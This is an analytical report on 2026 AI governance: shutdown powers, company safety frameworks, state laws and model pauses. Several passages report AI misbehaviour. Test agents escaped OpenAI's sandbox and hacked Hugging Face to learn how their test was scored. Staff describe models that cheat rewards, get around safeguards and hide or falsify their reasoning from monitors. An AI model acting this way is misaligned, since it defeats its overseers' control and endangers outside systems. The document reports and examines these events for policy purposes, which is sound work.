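The triggers are both too broad and too narrow. Concealing an action from a monitor counts as an incident, however trivial the action, and so does pursuing an unintended goal. If an agent hid a failed software test from its monitor, that could count as an incident. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over something so small, but the secretary would have a lot of discretion, and the bill does not say how strong the evidence must be.

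However, the secretary could not act on a danger that had not yet led to an incident. The bill also excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after escaping from a test, so the sponsors' example might not qualify. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and the department could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents escaped. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still in "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

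The sponsors' main reply to critics is that the country needs settled rules before an emergency. Lieu said it was "imperative" that the government have "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models", according to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026). Moran said that AI would keep advancing, "and it should". The events of June support the sponsors' point about process, but the bill would not have applied to Fable 5, because nobody alleged that the model had escaped control.

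### Dario Amodei's proposals and other developers' positions

Dario Amodei has proposed a statutory power that would apply earlier, allowing the government to block a model's deployment after an outside assessment. He has also proposed pauses in training.

Blocking a model before release does less damage than withdrawing it later, because customers do not yet depend on it. An outside assessment would also have helped in June, when the only published comparison between Fable 5 and weaker models came from Anthropic. But Congress would have to decide who chooses and pays the assessor, what level of danger would justify blocking a model, and whether officials could overrule a favourable result. If they could do so without stating their reasons, developers would be little better off than they are now.

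A training pause could deal with dangers that a ban on deployment would miss, such as an agent that escapes during a test or a powerful model that only the company's staff use. It would be harder to enforce, because inspectors would need access to a developer's data centres, or reliable records from them, to know that training had stopped, whereas anyone can see that a public service is offline. A pause in one country would also let foreign competitors catch up.

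Anthropic has a commercial interest in how such a law is written. It already pays for extensive testing, so mandatory assessment might burden a smaller rival more. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it wanted rules to protect it from competition. That accusation has been harder to sustain since June, because the power Amodei wants could have kept Anthropic's own best model off the market.

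OpenAI's position has changed. Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke licences. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". OpenAI's response to the GPT-5.6 review suggests that the company now supports government testing more clearly than it supports a government veto.

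Microsoft endorsed licensing for highly capable models in 2023. Meta has been more resistant to regulation, and in July 2025 it refused to sign the EU's code of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while xAI signed only its safety and security chapter. The Commission has the same powers over companies that did not sign, but Article 101 requires it to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

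### Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023

Italy made a developer take an AI service offline three years before the Fable 5 order. On 30 March 2023 its data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Garante published the order the next day.

The Garante said in its order that OpenAI had not properly informed people that it was using their data, and that there appeared to be no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train models. It also said that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although its terms excluded children under 13. The Garante mentioned a recent leak of users' conversations and payment details, and gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done in response to the order.

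OpenAI blocked ChatGPT throughout Italy because it could not serve people there without processing their data, although the Garante had not explicitly ordered it to switch the service off. Similarly, in June 2026 Anthropic could not exclude foreigners without excluding everyone. In both cases a government used a law written for another purpose, and the company could comply only by shutting down the service.

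On 12 April, after talks with OpenAI, the Garante published its conditions for ChatGPT's return and set a deadline of 30 April for most of them. OpenAI had to explain its use of data, let people object to it, provide a way to correct or delete false information, and ask users to confirm their age. It had until the end of September to introduce a system for verifying age. Because the list was public, anyone could compare it with what OpenAI did. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, about four weeks after it had gone offline.

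The investigation continued after the service returned. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it. In January 2025 the Garante used the same emergency power against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek. DeepSeek's developers had said that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them, and published conditions are of little use when a company denies the regulator's authority.

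### The four powers compared

| | EU AI Act | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Italy's order of 2023 | US order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A breach of the Act or a systemic risk | An incident outside structured testing | Suspected breaches of privacy law | Risk of use by foreign military intelligence |
| Standard of evidence | "Necessary and appropriate"; a prima facie infringement for interim measures | The secretary "determines" that an incident has occurred | Provisional findings, published in the order | An "unacceptable risk", with no supporting facts in the letter |
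| Notice | At least 10 working days, except in urgent cases | None required | None before the order; 20 days to respond to it | A 90-minute deadline by phone, by Anthropic's account, then a letter with immediate effect |
| Who decides | European Commission | Secretary of homeland security | Independent data-protection authority | Commerce secretary |
| Appeal | EU courts | The secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | Italian courts | Very limited court review |
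| Route back | Compliance or binding commitments | None specified, apart from appeal | Published conditions with deadlines | Private negotiation |
| Penalty | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $20 million a day | Up to 4% of turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher | Criminal and civil penalties |

The June order gave little notice, which is not unusual. Italy gave none, the bill would require none, and the Commission can skip notice in an emergency. A government that believes a model is dangerous will not want to wait two weeks. If Commerce had given Anthropic the EU's ordinary notice period of ten working days from 12 June, it would have ended on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened Mythos 5.

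The larger difference is in what the government tells the company. Italy told OpenAI what the company had done wrong and, within two weeks, what it had to fix. The Commission would have to state its exact grounds even in an emergency. Lutnick's letter gave Anthropic neither the facts behind the order nor the terms for lifting it. The Kill Switch Act would improve on this by letting companies challenge an order in court, but like the letter, it does not say when or how the secretary must end an order. Its sponsors could fix that by requiring each order to list the conditions for lifting it.

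These powers also differ in geographic reach. Italy could remove ChatGPT only from Italy, and the Commission could remove Fable 5 only from the EU market. An American order can make a model unavailable worldwide, because the developers and many of their servers are in the United States. Under the Kill Switch Act, only the company that received the order could ask for a review, so foreign customers would have no right to contest a shutdown.

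## What company safety frameworks promise and who can enforce them

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois do not give any official the power to stop a model, and their effect depends largely on what companies write in their own safety frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before any of the three states acted. Such frameworks became a foundation for the California and New York laws, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

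### How the frameworks treat hacking

The June order was about hacking, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no threshold for it. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, lists four dangers: models that help people make known chemical or biological weapons, models that help well-funded teams invent new ones, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and models that automate research. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first generation, maintain access controls, and test continually for jailbreaks. It makes no such promise about the classifiers that block Fable 5's hacking abilities. Version 3.3, in force when Anthropic released Fable 5, appears to have had the same gap, since Anthropic's list of later changes does not mention hacking.

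OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking ability. A model reaches the "High" level if it removes the bottlenecks that limit attackers, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. It reaches "Critical" if it can develop working exploits for unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

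For a model it rates High, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before outsiders can use it, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before staff use it on a large scale. For a model it rates Critical, the company promises to "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. In the September 2025 version, a model reached the level for hacking if it could help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. In April 2026, the company added a note to its announcement of that version, introducing "tracked capability levels" in some areas (Google DeepMind, 2025). According to a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms,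 an internal body must approve a safety case before Google deploys a model broadly (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*). A safety case is a documented argument that the risks are acceptable.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | 2, 15 April 2025 | 3.1, 17 April 2026 |
| Threshold for hacking | None | High and Critical | A critical capability level |
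| Needed before release | Nothing specific to hacking | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | An approved safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | An internal governance body |
| Who oversees the decision | The board and a trust, with some outside review | A committee of the board | Mainly Google itself |
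| Who can change the text | The board, after consulting the trust | Company leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | Google |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI says how it will respond if a government orders or asks it to hold back a model. Anthropic mentions export controls only as a reason to redact parts of a published report, and OpenAI mentions the US government mainly as a source of advice. Google came closer to giving governments a role in its February 2025 framework. It said it aimed to share information with the authorities if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious risk to the public that Google had not reduced.

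### Would the frameworks have stopped Fable 5?

Anthropic's policy allowed the release of Fable 5. It required protection against biological and chemical misuse, which the model had, and left protection against hacking to the company's judgement. Anthropic's most relevant statement, that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, was in its June announcement about Project Glasswing, not in the policy, so nobody had to certify that Fable 5's classifiers were good enough.

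If OpenAI had built the same model, the outcome would have depended on how OpenAI rated it. Mythos Preview had already done enough to clearly qualify as High, which would have allowed OpenAI's leadership to approve a public release with classifiers like Fable 5's. There is also a fair case for rating it Critical, which would have required OpenAI to stop developing it. The line between the two ratings depends on phrases such as "many hardened real-world critical systems", which OpenAI interprets for itself.

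Google's framework would probably have allowed the release too, if the internal body had accepted the argument for Fable 5's safeguards. The newsletter analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section "thin" and finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

None of the frameworks gave the government an agreed trigger for action, so on 12 June officials could not point to a published threshold that Anthropic had crossed. OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to such a trigger. On 7 August, OpenAI said publicly in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It also told the administration, although its rules for Critical models required neither disclosure. The NSA uses its own classified threshold.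 A company and the government could therefore disagree about whether a model is dangerous, with neither able to compare its test with the other's.

### How promises to pause have changed

According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy, dated 19 September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic kept that commitment in October 2024 but replaced fixed tests with a general argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. In May 2025 it narrowed its security standard, which no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders.

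On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the unconditional promise. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its policy page, Anthropic (2026), records a clarification on 2 April that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. This gives outsiders nothing to enforce, because any company is free to pause.

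OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, allowed it to release only models it rated medium risk or lower after adding safeguards, and to keep developing only those rated high risk or lower. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped rating models this way and made approval depend on whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure but objects that OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

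OpenAI promises to halt at Critical, but it also decides when the halt ends, because it writes the missing safety standard itself. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after the announcement about Astra, the company published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused some work and resumed some under new security rules, and it wrote that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that most of the document being rewritten dated from 2023. OpenAI had good reason to add detail, since the old text did not specify what a Critical model needed. But it was writing the rule when it already had a model the rule might apply to and delay had become expensive.

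The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, assesses nine leading companies twice a year. Its latest index found that Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

### Clauses about competitors

Competition is the main reason for these changes. Anthropic argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, it loses its ability to do safety research on the best models, and the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged in the rewritten policy that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

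OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable protection. The clause drew particular attention when it appeared, according to *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its safeguards, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

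The Fable 5 case shows how a company might use such a clause. The government restricted Fable 5's developer because the White House believed users could get past the model's guardrails and reach Mythos's abilities. If OpenAI had accepted that view, it could have cited it in June to argue for weaker safeguards on GPT-5.6. There is no sign that it did.

The condition about staying more protective than the competitor still allows companies to weaken their safeguards considerably. Suppose three companies' safeguards block 99%, 98% and 90% of attacks. The first two could each cite the third and drop to 91%. If a fourth company then released a similar model with almost no safeguards, they could drop further. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition, and each small reduction may look harmless given what others have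 already released.

Anthropic instead lists the situations in which it will delay. If it has a clear lead in developing a "highly capable" model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and its own protections are worse.

These commitments do not cover the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic would then have no clear lead, and its promise to match the others would not apply because one of them is careless. The commitments also cover only models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, so a model that excelled only at hacking would not count. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

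Anthropic must publish its comparison with competitors if the risk across the industry is high and it uses that comparison as part of its justification for going ahead. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, the board and the trust must approve it. Google's position is less specific, though ConductAtlas reports that the company considers its security measures fully effective only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

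### Do companies keep their promises?

Outside researchers can mostly check only what companies publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it. Some of those 11 may have had good security but not described it, because the details would help thieves. The scores are therefore better evidence of how much the public can verify than of what the companies did.

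*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) compared twelve frameworks with 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so all twelve lacked much of what the researchers looked for. A company can keep every promise in a framework like this and still manage its risks badly.

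Anthropic has published a review of its own compliance during the first year of its policy. It found that it had finished one round of tests three days late, left some basic techniques out of others, and changed one set of tests without updating the policy, as the text arguably required. Tests in one area were also not designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy called for. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk, and the lapses do look minor. It responded to the late tests by extending the interval from three months to six, which it said would avoid rushed work. That is plausible, but it also shows how easily a company can resolve a breach by changing the rule.

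### Boards, auditors and investors

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk is acceptable. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the board and whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. Neither body has to approve the decision first, except where the company relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

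The trust gained more influence in April 2026. It can now demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months, and it must approve the reviewers. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They can publish what they like as long as they protect confidential information, but they have no veto. Without a request from the trust, Anthropic must commission a full review only if a report covers a model that could automate AI research and the public version omits important information.

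Anthropic also commissions a yearly outside review, which will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor could therefore confirm that the required people signed a report without checking whether the classifiers worked. Employees may be better placed to notice a real problem, because at least 200 of them receive each risk report without redactions. Staff can also report violations anonymously.

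At OpenAI, the leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report. OpenAI can still rewrite the rest of its Preparedness Framework, but it cannot abolish that committee by doing so.

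Investors have less direct control. Fortune reported in October that Anthropic's planned share structure would give public shareholders almost none. Amazon, one of the company's largest investors, set off the events that took Fable 5 offline by talking to officials, not by using its rights as a shareholder. Going public would let investors sue the company over materially false statements, including statements about safety. But they would normally have to show that they had lost money, and a company that releases a risky model on time may be very profitable.

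### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, is the only one of the three laws in effect. It turns part of a voluntary framework into a legal duty. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and not mislead the public about whether it is doing so. The law defines such a risk as an incident causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The developer must also describe its thresholds and safeguards. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

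The law does not set the thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be. It requires no outside audit or approval before release, and it does not stop a company from weakening its framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, described the duty as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which reach $1 million per violation. A company must have annual revenue above $500 million to count as a large developer, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

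New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A first violation can cost up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the law will require yearly independent audits from 2028, which no other state does. An audit will make it harder for a company to ignore its framework unnoticed, but a company with an undemanding framework should pass easily.

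Companies can also choose which of their promises the law covers. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal purposes, with risk tiers for hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic likewise deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents. If only the legal document counts as a company's framework under SB 53, the company could break a promise made only in the more ambitious document without breaching its duty to follow its framework. It still could not mislead the public about what it had done.

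### A dispute over one sentence

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 within six weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it rated High for hacking. The group said OpenAI had released it without the safeguards against misbehaviour that the Preparedness Framework requires at that level. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy (the ability to work for long periods without human direction), which it said this model lacked. Nolan reports that OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure such autonomy.

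The framework's text mostly supports the Midas Project. In the column of required safeguards, OpenAI calls for protection against misalignment at the High level and does not mention autonomy. OpenAI relied on a phrase about hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, but that phrase is in the neighbouring column, which explains why the risk matters. OpenAI can reasonably argue that the explanation shows the requirement's purpose. Large-scale use inside the company, not public release, triggers the requirement, so the Midas Project would also have to show how widely OpenAI's staff were using the model.

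The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and no penalty has become public. The dispute shows a practical difficulty with enforcing SB 53. The company wrote the rule, interpreted it in a report published with the model, and ran the tests that decided whether it applied. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company's interpretation was wrong, using evidence that the company mostly controls.

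### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could hack, with the filters that normally stop them turned off. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. According to KQED, whose report is based on OpenAI's account, the models were working in a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only link to the internet was an internal service for fetching software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, gained wider privileges and moved between machines in OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access.

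The models then reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke in using stolen credentials and another unknown flaw. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without OpenAI's help, and counted more than 17,000 automated actions. The independent evaluator METR later found that about 700 agents had taken part, and that their activity seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored, not at stealing the answers.

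OpenAI had described this kind of failure fairly exactly 15 months earlier, when it wrote in its 2025 framework that a model able to get past "sandboxing or monitoring services" could undermine the company's ability to track and reduce every other risk. However, the framework's safeguards against misbehaviour were for large-scale internal deployment, and OpenAI has since acknowledged that it was not monitoring every training run and test in which models used tools.

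OpenAI now monitors all such training and testing for models at least as capable as Sol. If the monitoring system raises its most serious alert and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored.

According to KQED, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in because nobody was killed or injured, there was no catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. This is open to some argument, because the law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It excludes such deception only in tests designed to elicit it, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Even if the incident had been reportable, the report would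 have gone to the state's emergency office and not to the public, so other companies would not necessarily have learned what to guard against.

### California's lawsuit

Other states questioned OpenAI before California sued on 16 November. Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

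Bonta based the case on older and broader laws than SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers the community. Neither law depends on SB 53's narrow definition of an incident. The unfair competition law also lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could still support the case.

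Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran dangerous tests under strict control while it was ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. He says the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI learned of it only from Hugging Face. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, and that it has admitted to his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. He says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

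*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Such an order could matter much more than a fine under SB 53, because OpenAI could not amend the order the way it amends its framework.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. He also said OpenAI had cooperated with Bonta's office, which contradicts the complaint, and would continue to do so.

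The reply has some merit. When KQED reported on the break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed such escapes, and others may have kept quiet. If the most open companies are sued first, the rest will have a reason to disclose less. But a false assurance from OpenAI would not be excused because its competitors had the same problem. If OpenAI told the public that it was constantly watching its tests, its admission about gaps in monitoring is useful evidence for the state.

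The court has not ruled, and the suit came four months after the attack. A win would show that a state can enforce a company's safety promises without a law written for AI, but only once someone has been harmed or misled. It could also lead companies to promise less, because a precise statement such as "we monitor every test" is easier to prove false than a goal to monitor tests well. Anthropic already describes the targets in its safety roadmap as public goals and "not hard commitments". Vague promises would not protect a company from the nuisance claim in the same way, because that claim depends on the danger OpenAI created rather than on what it promised.

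## When companies hold back their own models

A company's behavior when delay is expensive is better evidence of its intentions than its written framework. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back frontier models without a government order. OpenAI acted under a threshold in its own framework, while Anthropic's policy probably did not require it to act.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

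Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next generation of models in November. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text and other data. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed this stage until January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Amodei wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, or how reliably it acts as its developers intend.

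Amodei (2026) announced the training delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay about slowing the whole industry. He wrote that stopping AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that companies had to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he said that neither a security incident nor a credible fear of one had caused the delay.

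*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours had spread that weekend about Anthropic using AI to find ways to defeat encryption. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Finding such weaknesses is not a security incident, so Amodei's statement can still be true. But a model that can find them is well worth stealing, which is a good reason to improve security before training a stronger one.

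Anthropic paused releases for no fixed length of time. This decision was separate from the six-week restriction, which some news reports described as a delay in releasing a finished model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on the release pause and on a third restriction, which applied to Anthropic's own staff.

| What Anthropic held back | Reason given | When the restriction ends |
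|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next generation | Security of the weights and alignment | January, or later if Anthropic is not "satisfied" with its progress |
| General release of new frontier models | Classifiers against misuse were not good enough for more capable models | When the classifiers improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Anthropic was still testing it and strengthening its monitoring and controls | No date given |

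Anthropic had also transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Nolan reports that the first group moved indefinitely. A company can restart a training run in a day, but it can't rebuild a research team that quickly, so the transfers are stronger evidence of a change in priorities than the new date.

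Outside evaluators from METR, the biological-risk specialist SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now work inside the company with what Amodei calls "employee-like access". This should let them notice problems that a published report would leave out, but it does not by itself give them the power to stop a model.

### Did Anthropic's policy require any of this?

Amodei presented the measures as voluntary first steps towards the legislation he wants, and the policy's text supports this. Its commitments to delay apply only to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. According to Constantin, Anthropic said in November that it had met its own threshold for such a speed-up, so those commitments had become relevant.

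Neither clearly applied, though. One depends on Anthropic having a clear lead, but Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". The other depends on strong evidence that every competitor has contained the risk, and Amodei would have less reason to ask Congress for new rules if he thought competitors had done so.

The pause in releases is closer to the policy, which sets a minimum standard for some classifiers. But Amodei applied a higher standard, based on what more capable models would need.

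Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, had concluded that the rewritten policy left "almost no meaningful commitments at all" on decisions about releases. The November delay fits that reading, because Anthropic could probably have started training on time without breaking a rule. For the same reason, outsiders could not complain of a breach if Anthropic started training in January after achieving little in the extra weeks.

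### OpenAI's "Critical" model

OpenAI's framework had a more direct effect on GPT-6 Astra. If a model is rated Critical, the framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release, and development must halt until OpenAI has specified what those safeguards must be.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level |
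| 18 August | Reported that it had paused some work and resumed some under new security rules |
| 1 September | Concluded that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released it to a limited set of organisations |
| 8 September | Was rolling it out in ChatGPT |

Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), a Korean-language summary of OpenAI's announcement. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated no higher than High. Sol had found only some of the building blocks of a browser attack. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that, in expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working exploits.

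OpenAI therefore released Astra broadly about a month after its first public warning and only a week after the formal rating. WBAP's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Is Rolling Out* (2026) describes Astra as the first model OpenAI has deployed broadly at the Critical level.

Whether OpenAI complied with the framework depends on what counts as specifying the safeguards. If the August security rules were the missing standard, OpenAI stopped, wrote the standard and resumed work, as the framework allows. But OpenAI wrote in the same announcement that it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, which suggests that the standard was unfinished when work resumed.

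OpenAI limited the general version of Astra to defensive security work and released the stronger functions in steps through Daybreak, its programme for defenders, ITmedia NEWS (2026) reported. In November it added a specialised model for finding and fixing flaws, which it had trained to stay within the scope that researchers set, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Anthropic had used much the same arrangement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

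InfoQ also reports that monitors became substantially worse at detecting problems by reading Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI's safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour depend partly on such monitoring. Astra was thus more capable of doing damage than earlier models and harder to monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes outside evaluations of the model's alignment by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute. The institute also evaluated how easily the model could be monitored.

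OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, rates GPT-6.2 Astra Critical. The company had first given a model that rating eleven weeks earlier.

### What the British tests add

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute published independent evidence for both ratings in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Each model took over the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help in every run it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over this network, which was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in.

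The test therefore separates the two models OpenAI rated Critical from one it rated High, which suggests that the ratings reflect a real difference in ability. In April, the best model the institute had tested, Mythos Preview, could only sometimes take over a much easier network.

The results are limited because nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended. OpenAI's definition of Critical also refers to many real systems with strong defences, so a test on one simulated network can't fully establish that a model meets it.

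The institute also ran the models with their safeguards off, so it measured what Astra can do without them. OpenAI's decision to release Astra depends on the safeguards limiting what customers can get the model to do. The median cost per run was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, so an attacker who got past the safeguards would not need much money. The results appeared almost three months after the public began using the first of the two models, too late to inform the decision to release it.

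### What staff told Axios

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report of 24 November (Mills, 2026). The report cites more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, who said the models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

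They described two technical problems. The first arises in reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve models by rewarding them for passing tests. More capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, including by getting around safety measures. The second is that models have begun to hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors. One researcher said that models smarter than their developers would "be able to trick us successfully".

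Some insiders think researchers can solve these problems, while others say the companies should stop training new models. Staff have also debated whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and some fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety.

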